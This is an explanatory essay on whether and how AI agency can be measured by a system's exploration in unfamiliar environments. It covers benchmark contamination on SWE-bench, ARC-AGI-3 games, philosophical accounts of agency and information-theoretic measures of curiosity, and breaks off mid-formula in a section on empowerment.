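# Measuring AI agency by how well a system finds things out in unfamiliar environments

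## What it means to measure agency by learning in unfamiliar settings

Researchers in artificial intelligence commonly use "agency" to mean a system's capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals and to adjust to what it observes. They disagree about whether agency requires anything more. The question now matters in practice because companies build AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and evaluators want to compare how much agency these systems have. Evaluators usually give a system tasks of the kind its developers trained it for and count its successes. Some researchers propose instead putting the system in a setting that its training did not cover and whose rules nobody has given it, then watching how it explores, what it chooses to try and how well it learns from the results.

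An agent acts on an environment, such as a computer's file system or a game. It receives an observation from the environment and responds with an action, which changes the environment and leads to a new observation. Most AI agents today are built around a language model, a program that takes in text (often images too) and produces text. The model cannot open a file or press a key by itself. The software around it, called the harness, passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember.

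A score depends on the harness as well as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move of a puzzle game and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game afresh each turn and scored 13.3%. It scored 38.3% with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories.

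### A bug to fix and a game without instructions

We can compare two agents. The first fixes software bugs and is tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024, drawn from real bug reports on public Python projects. The agent receives the text of a report and the original code, and must change the code to fix the bug. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the others passed before and should still pass.

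The other agent faces one of the games that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning.

A repaired bug is good evidence that the system can deliver work somebody wanted, but much weaker evidence of how it did so. It may have traced the fault through code it had never seen, or applied a routine its developers had trained it to use on thousands of similar bugs. It may also have reproduced a fix from its training data, since the projects and their fixes are public.

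OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence of that last possibility. Researchers had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, although it later estimated in an audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

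A model that can recite a repair when coaxed may not rely on recitation when it works. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing reliance by disguising the bugs. They renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote some of the code and paraphrased the bug reports, without changing the program's behaviour or the bug. The share of problems solved fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points across four models. Where they tested each disguise separately, renaming caused most of the drop and paraphrasing caused almost none. In the two models whose actions they categorised, more than 80% of the extra actions on the disguised bugs were listing, searching, reading and trial runs. On one bug, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones to reach the same repair.

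Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself made the problems harder by applying it to 110 bugs that postdate the release of GPT-5.4-mini, one of their models. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise did not add difficulty. This evidence is weak, because 17.27% is only about 19 bugs, and a loss in the same proportion as on the older set would have been only four or five. All four models tested were also cheaper or older ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the leading models.

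Familiarity explains only part of the models' success. One of them, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, still solved two thirds of the disguised problems. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed cases that its method flagged as contaminated, the scores of the ten best entries fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, whose problems are generally harder. Overlap with public code also differs between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents write whole programs from a specification, then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also occurred in the public original. That share exceeded one half on 24 to 30 tasks for three Claude models, but on no tasks for eight other models. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), successful solutions to refactoring and test-writing tasks did not look like copies of the human ones. The contribution of stored answers therefore varies with the model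 and the task, and it cannot be determined from the final score.

A system can't recall the answers to a new game whose rules are kept private. If it plays well, that is evidence that it can go from ignorance to competence, and fairly quickly if it wins in few moves. It is little evidence that the system would make a good programmer. The games are also only partly unfamiliar. Those in *ARC-AGI-3* are designed for players who already expect objects to persist, collide and fall. Developers can also train a model on so many similar games that it has little left to discover. The foundation believes this kind of training has happened, by design or by accident, with its two earlier tests. When Gemini 3 took one of them, the prompt contained grids of plain numbers and never named the test, yet the model's reasoning matched the numbers to colours using the test's own colour scheme.

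These games are no longer beyond AI systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the human baseline for move efficiency in 2026. How to interpret such a result is still an open question.

### Exploring and learning

Exploration is acting to learn about an environment rather than acting on what one already knows, and the two compete for the same moves. A player who presses a key just to see what happens may lose ground, but without ever doing so may not find the winning move. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "planning to learn" for choosing an action for what it will reveal, even when it brings no immediate progress. Bug-fixing agents also explore, as the 217 actions on the disguised bug show, but the programmer and the player differ in how far they can get without exploring.

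A language model stores its long-term knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In most of these tests the weights stay fixed, so the model learns from its current input instead, including the record of its own earlier moves. Researchers call this in-context learning. What the model learns this way is lost when the session ends, unless the harness saves notes.

In-context learning does not by itself require exploration, because someone else may have supplied the evidence. One of the artificial worlds in *ExplorationBench* (2026), a test from researchers at Fudan University, Tencent and Tsinghua University, is a small programming language with a faulty manual. According to the manual, the instruction `EMIT(100)` should print 100, but it prints 127. If an evaluator pastes a well-chosen list of programs and outputs into the prompt, the evaluator has already done part of the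 work, and the system only has to spot the pattern. If the system must write the programs itself, it also has to work out which ones are worth running.

It helps to follow this example through, because it contains four stages that a test can score separately.

1. **Noticing what is unknown.** A system that trusts the manual has no reason to investigate numbers at all. Something must prompt it to treat the manual's account as a guess.
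2. **Choosing a probe**, which is a single action or experiment made to learn how the environment works. Having seen 127, a system might suppose that the language adds 27 to every number. `EMIT(0)` would print 27, which fits that idea perfectly, and also fits the true rule. `EMIT(1)` is the better choice. Addition would give 28, and the language prints 26.
3. **Updating beliefs.** The result rules out addition. What fits is an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. A system could run the right experiment and still miss this, or cling to addition and dismiss the 26 as an oddity.
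4. **Acting on the new belief.** To print 100, the system must now write `EMIT(127)`. It may be able to state the rule and still forget to apply it inside a longer program.

An evaluator can score whether a system notices what it doesn't know by recording whether it asks for information, or says that it is unsure, before it commits itself. The log shows which probes the system chose, and the evaluator can compare the outcome with what happens when the system is given results from a fixed series of probes. To test beliefs, the evaluator can ask the system to state the rules. To test action, the evaluator can use held-out tasks that the system sees only after it has explored. *ExplorationBench* measures probe selection, reported rules and use of the rules separately, and scores on the three do not rise and fall together. *ARC-AGI-3* uses a different division: exploration, modelling, goal-setting,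 and planning and execution. It adds goal-setting because players have to discover the aim of each game. But a game's result combines all four, so a low result does not show which of them caused it.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do when a task requires it, while propensity is what it tends to do when nothing requires it. For example, a person or a language model may be able to check a reference but rarely do so.

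Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built an experiment around it. A model had to stack the two tallest of a few blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but every measurement carried a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers told it about the error, and that repeated measurements would improve the estimate. Separately, they gave it the sole task of estimating one block's height, which showed how well it could measure. From that they simulated the towers it would build if it brought its full measuring skill to the job. Their score for goal-directedness, which they define as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", is

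GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the average result the model achieved, R₀ the result of choosing blocks at random, and R* the result with full use of its own abilities. Suppose that random pairs come to 15 cm, that full use of the model's skill would give 17 cm, and that its towers average 16 cm. Its score is then one half. A clumsy measurer that does its best can still score 1, because the yardstick is its own skill.

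Most models fell short of 1, especially where they had to gather information. They measured reasonably well when measuring was the whole task, but often took too few measurements when it was only one step in building a tower. Encouraging prompts helped somewhat. The researchers ran the models in March and April 2025, and several were already older than that, so the results are now out of date. The researchers also had trouble testing the reasoning models of the time. The method is still useful because it distinguishes a model that cannot gather evidence from one that stops too soon.

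An unexplained game measures a system's capability to explore, because a player cannot make progress without exploring. A high score does not show the system's propensity to explore when it does not have to, such as whether it would look into something odd during an office task that it could finish without doing so.

### Three claims about inquiry and agency

People who favour testing agents in unfamiliar settings may have any of three claims in mind, and the three are easy to confuse.

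One view is that finding things out is part of agency itself. Chai and Railton come close to this in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They argue that acting on an expectation always tests it, and so "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry". But learning is only one of their seven capacities, and a system weak in it might be strong in the others. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) instead treats agency as what makes intervention possible, and learning as part of intelligence, which manages how well the intervention goes. On that view, a system could be an agent without learning anything.

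A different claim is that inquiry is a good sign of agency, as a fever can be a sign of infection without being the infection itself. This claim depends on how reliable the sign is. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) write about awareness in machines, but their warning also applies to agency. A system may succeed at a task without the underlying competence, because it memorised the answers or the test was flawed, and it may fail despite having the competence. They adopt a definition of capability on which a system must succeed reliably, under suitable conditions, when it tries, and not by coincidence, so one brilliant game is not enough. They recommend batteries of varied tasks, with checks on whether performance holds up under disturbance and in new conditions.

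The most modest claim is that learning in unfamiliar settings is a useful ability to measure, however agency is defined and even if the word is too vague to define. Ying and colleagues argue for new games largely on this basis. They want to know how well machines build and revise an internal model of a new environment, because machines will need to do so when they join a new workplace or do scientific research.

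Evidence bears on the three claims differently. Whether inquiry is part of agency is a conceptual question that no score can settle, because people who agree about everything a system did may still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Whether inquiry is a good sign of agency is partly an empirical question. It would help to know whether the children and animals that most people already regard as agents explore in a distinctive way, and whether AI systems that explore well in one setting also do so in others. The modest claim requires only tests that consistently measure the ability and predict something evaluators care about, such as how a system behaves in ordinary work. If a machine beats people at a game that comes without instructions, the result therefore supports the modest claim most directly. Someone who doubts that the machine is an agent may take the same result as evidence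 against treating inquiry as a sign of agency.

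## Arguments for and against treating inquiry as the mark of agency

Treating inquiry as the mark of agency means holding that a system is an agent because it finds things out for itself, and that a system that cannot do so is a poor agent or not an agent at all. No single author makes the whole argument, which draws on a definition of intelligence published in 2019 by François Chollet, later a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, and on Chai and Railton's account of what happens when a system acts.

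### The argument, premise by premise

Chollet argues that a developer can make a system perform a task well by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that its performance then reflects the developer's efforts more than its own ability. Suppose two chess programs play equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a hundred million. They would rank equally in a tournament, but Chollet would rate the first as more intelligent because he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. To compare systems in this way, an evaluator has to consider the range of tasks, what each system knew at the outset, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks depart from that knowledge and experience.

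In the test Chollet published with the definition, the test-taker saw a few pairs of grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. This involved no exploration. *ARC-AGI-3* applies the same idea to games, on the grounds that an agent in a real environment seldom receives the information it needs and has to act to get it. Efficiency here means using few moves the first time a system plays a game, so a system that blindly tries everything scores worse than one that soon forms an idea of the rules.

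The full argument then runs as follows.

1. Skill at a familiar task may owe more to what developers supplied than to the system.
2. The system's own contribution is its efficiency in acquiring skills that nobody supplied.
3. Where nobody explains the environment, a system can acquire skills efficiently only by exploring well.
4. A system is an agent to the extent that its behaviour is its own contribution.
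5. Exploring well in an unfamiliar environment is therefore what marks a system as an agent.

Premise 4, the step from intelligence to agency, does not follow from Chollet's definition. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), gives it some support. They define the right action as the one that will make an agent most successful, and add that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it depends on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes the passage on autonomy, and many writers about AI agents rely on it. If autonomy is part of agency, something like premise 4 follows.

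A second argument, which doesn't rely on a definition of intelligence, is Chai and Railton's claim that acting on an expectation always tests it. They add that chance or outside help may solve an organism's problems, but that we can credit the organism itself with a success partly because it keeps adjusting to the gap between what it expected and what happened. Their example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and whose play improved as its developers removed human input.

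### Where the argument weakens

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. One speaker doubts that our sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. That is enough for a good test of intelligence, but premise 2 also requires that nothing else in the system's performance count as the system's own.

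Premise 3 holds only where a system has to explore to get evidence. A system that learned quickly from Chollet's original grids would be intelligent by his definition without having chosen any of its observations. Exploration is therefore necessary because of how the games are designed, not because of the definition. *ARC-AGI-3* connects goal-setting with an agent's intrinsic drive, but the designers of each game have fixed the winning condition in advance. A player has to infer that condition and needs no aim of its own beyond winning.

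Premise 4 has a more serious problem, because where a competence came from is different from what a system now does with it. People get their reflexes from evolution and much of their knowledge from teachers, yet a doctor who treats a patient exactly as her professors taught her is still acting. Chai and Railton give the simpler example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that it has some claim to being an agent, although it presumably inherited most of this behaviour.

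The argument from expectations avoids that difficulty but has two others. First, an action tests an expectation only if the system compares the outcome with what it expected and can revise that expectation. A factory arm that repeats a fixed movement will close on empty air if a part is missing, and will do the same next time. Second, testing an expectation in passing is different from acting to find something out. A commuter who catches her usual bus tests her belief that it will come, but she isn't exploring. If every action is inquiry, inquiry cannot distinguish an agent that fixes a familiar bug from one that works out a game nobody has explained to it, since both test expectations at every step.

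The narrower claim that responding to surprise is part of agency still stands. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) defends a similar claim, that an agent must be able to change over time how it transforms its inputs, though this ability alone doesn't make it an agent. One mathematical definition of an agent likewise refers to both its plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its later actions, and its empowerment, which is how much its actions influence its later observations. Other accounts don't require learning. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) identifies agency with deliberation that uses a model of the world and explicitly sets aside learning agents, but allows that different fields may need different concepts.

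A system's expectations fail more often in unfamiliar environments, which gives an evaluator more chances to see whether the system revises them. This is a reason to treat inquiry as good evidence of agency, but it doesn't establish that inquiry is the mark of agency.

### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, share Chollet's dislike of narrow skill and draw a different conclusion from it. They describe intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure for an agent π is

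Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one whose description is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. Simple environments dominate the sum, which rewards agents for preferring simple explanations. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition of intelligence and not as a practical test.

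They illustrate the measure with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose expected reward is very high in chess and low almost everywhere else. They compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. This learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They rate it above Deep Blue because Deep Blue cannot exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess.

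The random tenth of its actions is the most basic kind of exploration, but it earns nothing by itself. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to collect 0.9 units of reward per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2 units, and then collects 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the explorer has 36 units and the other agent has about 90. The explorer catches up only after 640 cycles. Whether the exploration was wise depends on how long the game lasts and how much we value early rewards.

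The best argument for measuring agency by success across many environments is that we care about inquiry because of what it makes possible, and such a measure already gives credit for inquiry wherever it helps. A separate bonus for exploring would reward an agent that kept exploring long after it had learned all it needed.

Legg and Hutter's measure is incomplete as an account of agency. They treat any rule that turns a history of observations and rewards into actions as an agent, including one that always acts at random, so their measure can rank agents but can't determine which systems are agents. Their formula also doesn't penalize built-in knowledge. A developer who foresaw enough of the environments could raise a system's score by writing in the answers, and Chollet wanted to exclude skill gained this way.

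### Goals, autonomy and profiles

Most definitions of an AI agent refer to goals and autonomy. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a definition to separate agents from ordinary software. Their definition, as Baxter (2009) quotes it, is that an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time "in persuit of its own agenda", so as to affect what it senses later.

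*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives the main reason for treating goals as central to agency, which is that they distinguish directed behaviour from behaviour that is undirected or merely habitual. As Chai and Railton observe, a grain of sand in a current may follow the same path as a swimming larva, but only the larva's movement serves a goal. Likewise, a system that visits every corner of an unknown place is exploring only if it goes there to learn something. Inquiry therefore requires a goal, but a system may pursue a goal without inquiring.

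Autonomy also matters for the practical work of designing, operating and governing agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality because each raises different questions for that work. They do not treat exploration as a separate dimension, but a system that is good at finding things out would presumably rate higher on efficacy or generality. This is reasonable if the concern is what the system can bring about.

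Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object that goals and autonomy are not enough to define agency. A single scale of autonomy is misleading, because a robot may work alone on an orderly factory floor but be helpless in a crowded street, or steer itself while people choose its destinations. They require that an agent's actions be based on its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and be explainable by them. On this view, a rational agent gathers information when it expects the information to improve its later performance. If it already understood its world, it would have no reason to explore, but it would be just as much an agent.

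Chai and Railton propose a profile of seven capacities instead of a single mark of agency. The capacities belong together because they work together. For example, an expectation helps a system to choose, and learning keeps the expectation accurate. Their account can accommodate the larva, the chess program and the human adult without requiring a yes or no answer to whether each is an agent, and I think this is its chief advantage over a single criterion.

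A drawback of treating agency as a profile of abilities is that two systems often can't be ranked. If one plans better and the other learns better, the account doesn't determine which has more agency, and a test of exploration measures only part of each system's profile.

### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption in all of these accounts that agency is something a system has. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people give one another, and sometimes machines, in particular social settings. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn (2001), who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They say researchers should instead ask when people begin to treat something as an agent.

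Some evidence for the attribution view, on which agency is something people attribute to a system, comes from grammar. Some languages, including Samoan, can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw a rock" and "the boy fell", which shows anthropologists whom speakers regard as acting. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people who had talked with a chatbot found it agent-like and others did not. If agency were simply a property of the model, some of these people would be mistaken, but on the attribution view there is no fact beyond their attributions for them to be mistaken about.

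Their most persuasive argument is that a company may find it easier to blame its product when something goes wrong if it has described the product as increasingly agentic. A high score on a test of "agency" could have the same effect.

One reply is that people attribute agency in response to features of the system. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on such judgements that varied how far an AI system was free of outside control and generated its own goals and means, while holding its efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. Such experiments make sense only if one can describe those features independently of how people react to them. Timaite and Castelle could accept this, and could also accept that one model solves an unexplained game in fewer moves than another, but they would deny that the difference is an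 amount of agency. Their objection is therefore a strong one against calling the measured ability "agency", but it does not affect the measurement of exploration.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) also denies that agency belongs to a system by itself, but does not conclude that agency can't be measured. In the paper's account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in light of that goal. To decide whether a system meets each of these four conditions, an observer must first make a choice that the system doesn't determine. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

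- **Boundary.** A person feeling the way with a stick may or may not include the stick. The same question arises over the harness of a language model, which an evaluator can count as the model's memory or as part of its surroundings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly three times as high with one harness as with another.
- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to act, whereas a bird flapping its wings does. In a formal causal model, though, the verdict can change with the variables that the modeller includes.
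- **Goal.** One can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle has to separate the meaningful goals from the empty ones.
- **Adaptation.** Consider a fixed rule that assigns an action to every input. It is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

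The last choice matters most for tests of inquiry. A language model that plays an unexplained game with fixed weights makes different moves as the record of play grows. An evaluator who looks at the moves will see the model adapt, but one who checks whether the rule relating input to output has changed will find that it hasn't, because the weights stay the same. Both can be right about the model, but they will disagree about whether it meets the fourth condition.

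Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, a measurement that depends on a frame can still be useful. Speed, for example, depends on a frame of reference and is still worth measuring. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses measures of agenthood that depend on a chosen boundary, a time horizon and other settings, so it limits its claims to comparisons between systems with matching settings. An evaluator of AI systems who took this approach would fix the harness, the time allowed and what counts as learning before comparing two scores.

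It is less clear how to choose the frame. Abel and colleagues mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, for instance to predict its behavior. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) finds that approach less promising than a theory in which the agent itself determines its action, because the initiation of action is what needs explaining.

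In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) takes a more modest approach, borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, to the similar dispute over how to define intelligence. On this view, definitions of vague words are more or less satisfactory, rather than true or false. A good one is exact, simple, fruitful for science and close to the way people already use the word. Zoologists, for example, gained by redefining "fish" to exclude whales. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact but too far from ordinary use. Defining agency as inquiry is fairly exact, since one can count moves and score predictions. Whether it is close enough to ordinary use is more doubtful and should be checked against particular cases.

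### Three test cases

The first case is an expert that never explores, such as Deep Blue. The second is a curious system with no goals of its own, such as a program that goes wherever its predictions are improving fastest. The third is Chai and Railton's robot vacuum cleaner, which learns a map of a room by wandering at random, starts up periodically to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton discuss the vacuum, and Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue. The other verdicts below come from applying each account.

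| Account | Expert that never explores | Curious system | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry as the mark | Not an agent, or barely one | A clear agent | A slight agent, because it learns the map |
| Success in many environments | Low intelligence, despite great skill | Low, unless what it learns earns reward | Low, since it handles one kind of task |
| Goals and autonomy | An agent with a narrow goal | An agent only if curiosity counts as a goal | A simple agent |
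| Chai and Railton's profile | Strong in planning, weak in learning | Strong in learning, weak in goal-directedness | An agent with a low profile |

Timaite and Castelle hold that whether a system is an agent always depends on who treats it as one, and in what setting. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum may say that it "missed" a corner but still send the complaint to the manufacturer. Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on the frame of reference, which includes whether better prediction counts as a meaningful goal.

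Experts are the hardest case for the view that inquiry is the mark of agency, because they may rarely need to inquire. A defender can reply that agency requires only the capacity to inquire. A locksmith who knows every lock in town may not experiment for years, but would start as soon as an unfamiliar lock arrived. This reply counts the locksmith as an agent but excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is awkward because Deep Blue chooses its moves to win against an opponent who is trying to stop it, and responds to whatever the opponent does. Its failing looks more like narrowness than a lack of agency.

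AlphaGo, which Chai and Railton class as a specialist agent, makes the defender's view even harder to maintain. It explored an enormous number of Go positions while training against itself. If past exploration is enough for agency, evaluators could establish a system's agency from its training history, without testing it in an unfamiliar environment. If only present exploration counts, AlphaGo lost much of its agency when its training ended, although it had by then become good at Go.

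The curious system supports inquiry as the mark of agency less than it first seems to, because a drive to improve one's predictions is itself a goal. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) builds a research programme around such a drive, and criticises current training and evaluation for neglecting the conditions in which biological agency develops, such as limited senses, limited computing power and the constant need to act under uncertainty. Legg and Hutter's shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, remarks that without any objective an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. The curious system's intelligence does have them, since one can watch it abandon a corner that it has learned to predict. It is therefore also an agent on the goal-directed account, with inquiry as its goal.

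Evolution gave animals their curiosity, and few people deny them agency for that reason. This counts against the objection that a program's goal is not its own because a programmer installed it. A better question is whether the program can form and revise its goals, as Chai and Railton say people and other natural agents do.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would generate causal theories to explain data and use them to answer questions. Its designers intend it not to be an agent, because it would have no persistent goals and would not act to bring about a preferred state of the world. If the design works, sophisticated learning can exist without agency. Scientist AI is a weaker counterexample to the claim about exploration, because a system that only explains the data it receives does not choose what to observe next.

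That distinction also determines whether the vacuum counts as an agent. The vacuum learns, but it maps by wandering at random, so it doesn't select places for what they might reveal. Its dust checks come closer to inquiry, since it starts up in order to find something out, although it does so on a schedule. The vacuum should count as an agent if inquiry means only learning from the results of actions, but not, or not yet, if it means choosing what to test. To tell a better vacuum from this one, an evaluator would have to record where it went next and whether its unfinished map gave it a reason to go there.

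## Mathematical measures of information seeking

To judge whether a robot vacuum had a good reason to enter one room before another, an evaluator needs a measure of how much it could learn in each room. Several such measures exist, most of them from research on intrinsic motivation, a drive or reward for novelty, learning or control that does not depend on an external goal. Designers give an artificial agent an intrinsic reward when its real goal offers no feedback for a long time, as in a large maze with one prize. An evaluator can use the same formulas to score how an existing agent explores.

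The formulas all use bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so heads carries 1 bit and an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries 3. Entropy (H) is the average surprise over all outcomes. Mutual information (I) is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another.

### Novelty and surprise

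Novelty measures how rarely an agent has been somewhere. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, define it, apart from a small correction for places not yet visited, as

novelty(s) = −log₂ p(s)

where s is a state, such as a location or a screen in a game, and p(s) is the share of its time that the agent has spent there. A place where it has spent half its time scores 1 bit, and one where it has spent a hundredth scores about 6.6. An agent that maximises novelty over the long run spreads its visits evenly. It does so whether or not a place has anything left to teach, so a room that it mapped long ago becomes attractive again once it has been away for long enough.

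Surprise depends on what the agent expected:

surprise = −log₂ P̂(s′ | s, a)

Here P̂ is the agent's own estimate of the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Rewarding surprise is meant to send an agent towards the gaps in its knowledge, but it fails where outcomes are random. If a screen shows random black and white dots, the agent can never learn to predict the next pattern, so the thousandth look surprises it as much as the first. An agent rewarded for surprise will therefore stay in front of the screen, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Gruaz and colleagues show that the problem never goes away, because once the agent's estimates are correct, an action whose outcome is certain gives no reward, while a random one still gives a reward equal, on average, to its full entropy.

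### Expected information gain

Expected information gain counts only what an observation is likely to reveal about the rules:

expected information gain = H(R) − H(R | O) = H(O) − H(O | R)

R is the unknown rule and O is the outcome of a probe. The first expression is the agent's present uncertainty about the rule minus the uncertainty it expects to have left after the probe. The second, which always gives the same number, is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the rule.

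Suppose that eight rules are equally likely, which makes 3 bits of uncertainty. If four rules predict that a lamp will light and four predict that it won't, either result leaves four rules, or 2 bits, so the probe gains 1 bit. If only one rule predicts light, the lamp has a one in eight chance of lighting and identifying the rule. Otherwise it stays dark and leaves seven rules, or 2.81 bits. On average 2.46 bits remain, so the expected gain is only about 0.54 bits. Three probes that each halve the remaining possibilities always find the rule, whereas testing the rules one at a time takes 4.4 probes on average and sometimes seven.

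The same arithmetic applies to the programming language with the faulty manual. A system that gave equal odds to addition and exclusive-or would gain 1 bit of information from `EMIT(1)` and none from `EMIT(0)`, which would output 27 under either operation.

Suppose that each look at the noisy screen shows one random dot, black or white. The uncertainty about the dot is 1 bit, but someone who knew every rule would be just as uncertain, so the second expression gives an expected information gain of 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that when the hidden facts completely determine the outcome of a probe, the gain equals the entropy of the outcome. Seeking surprise therefore differs from seeking information only when there is noise, and in a world without randomness an agent can do well by choosing the probe whose result it finds hardest to predict.

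The zero also depends on what counts as a rule. Csaky's model of the world counts each random event among the hidden facts an agent might learn, then marks the facts that matter for a purpose. Without that restriction, every random dot would add a bit of knowledge about the world, so an evaluator who reports information gain has to say what the information is about.

Some moves reveal nothing themselves but make later discoveries possible. Fetching the key to a locked cabinet doesn't show what is inside, but nobody can look inside without it. Csaky proves that an agent that values only the information gained from its next step can rate such a move no higher than a useless one, and so can leave any amount of uncertainty unresolved. The agent has to plan a sequence of moves and add up what the whole sequence is expected to reveal.

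Many agents have no list of possible rules and only count what has followed each action. For these, Gruaz and colleagues measure how much an observation changes the agent's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In a world of 100 states, the agent first gives each state a 1% chance of following the pull of a lever. After one pull, its estimate for the state it reached rises to 50.5%, and its predictions change by 0.93 bits. If the next pull leads to the same state, the estimate rises to 67%, and the predictions change by only 0.08 bits. As the record grows, each new result changes the predictions less, so the reward also dies away for a random lever, though more slowly.

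### Learning progress

Learning progress measures how much better an agent's predictions have become:

learning progress = L(old model; D) − L(new model; D)

L is the total surprise, in bits, of a stretch of observations D under a model. *Artificial Agency Program*, also by Csaky, measures progress as the fall in L from an old model to a new one, an approach it adopts from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. If the old model gave each of ten observations a probability of one quarter and the new model gave each a probability of one half, L falls from 20 bits to 10, so the progress is 10 bits. In Csaky's version, both models predate the observations used to score them, so an agent can't earn the reward by memorising what it has just seen.

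The measure rewards time spent on patterns that the agent is getting better at predicting. A random screen yields no progress, because a model that gives each colour a probability of one half cannot improve. A lamp that the agent fully understands also yields no progress.

Unlike expected information gain, learning progress can be measured without listing the possible rules, but it depends on the learner. A decisive experiment provides the same information to everyone who starts with the same beliefs, yet a learner that doesn't see what the result implies makes no progress. If a pattern takes long study before any of it makes sense, learning progress will also be zero for most of that time, so an agent rewarded for progress may give up too soon.

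### Empowerment

Empowerment concerns control. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. In its simplest form it is

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

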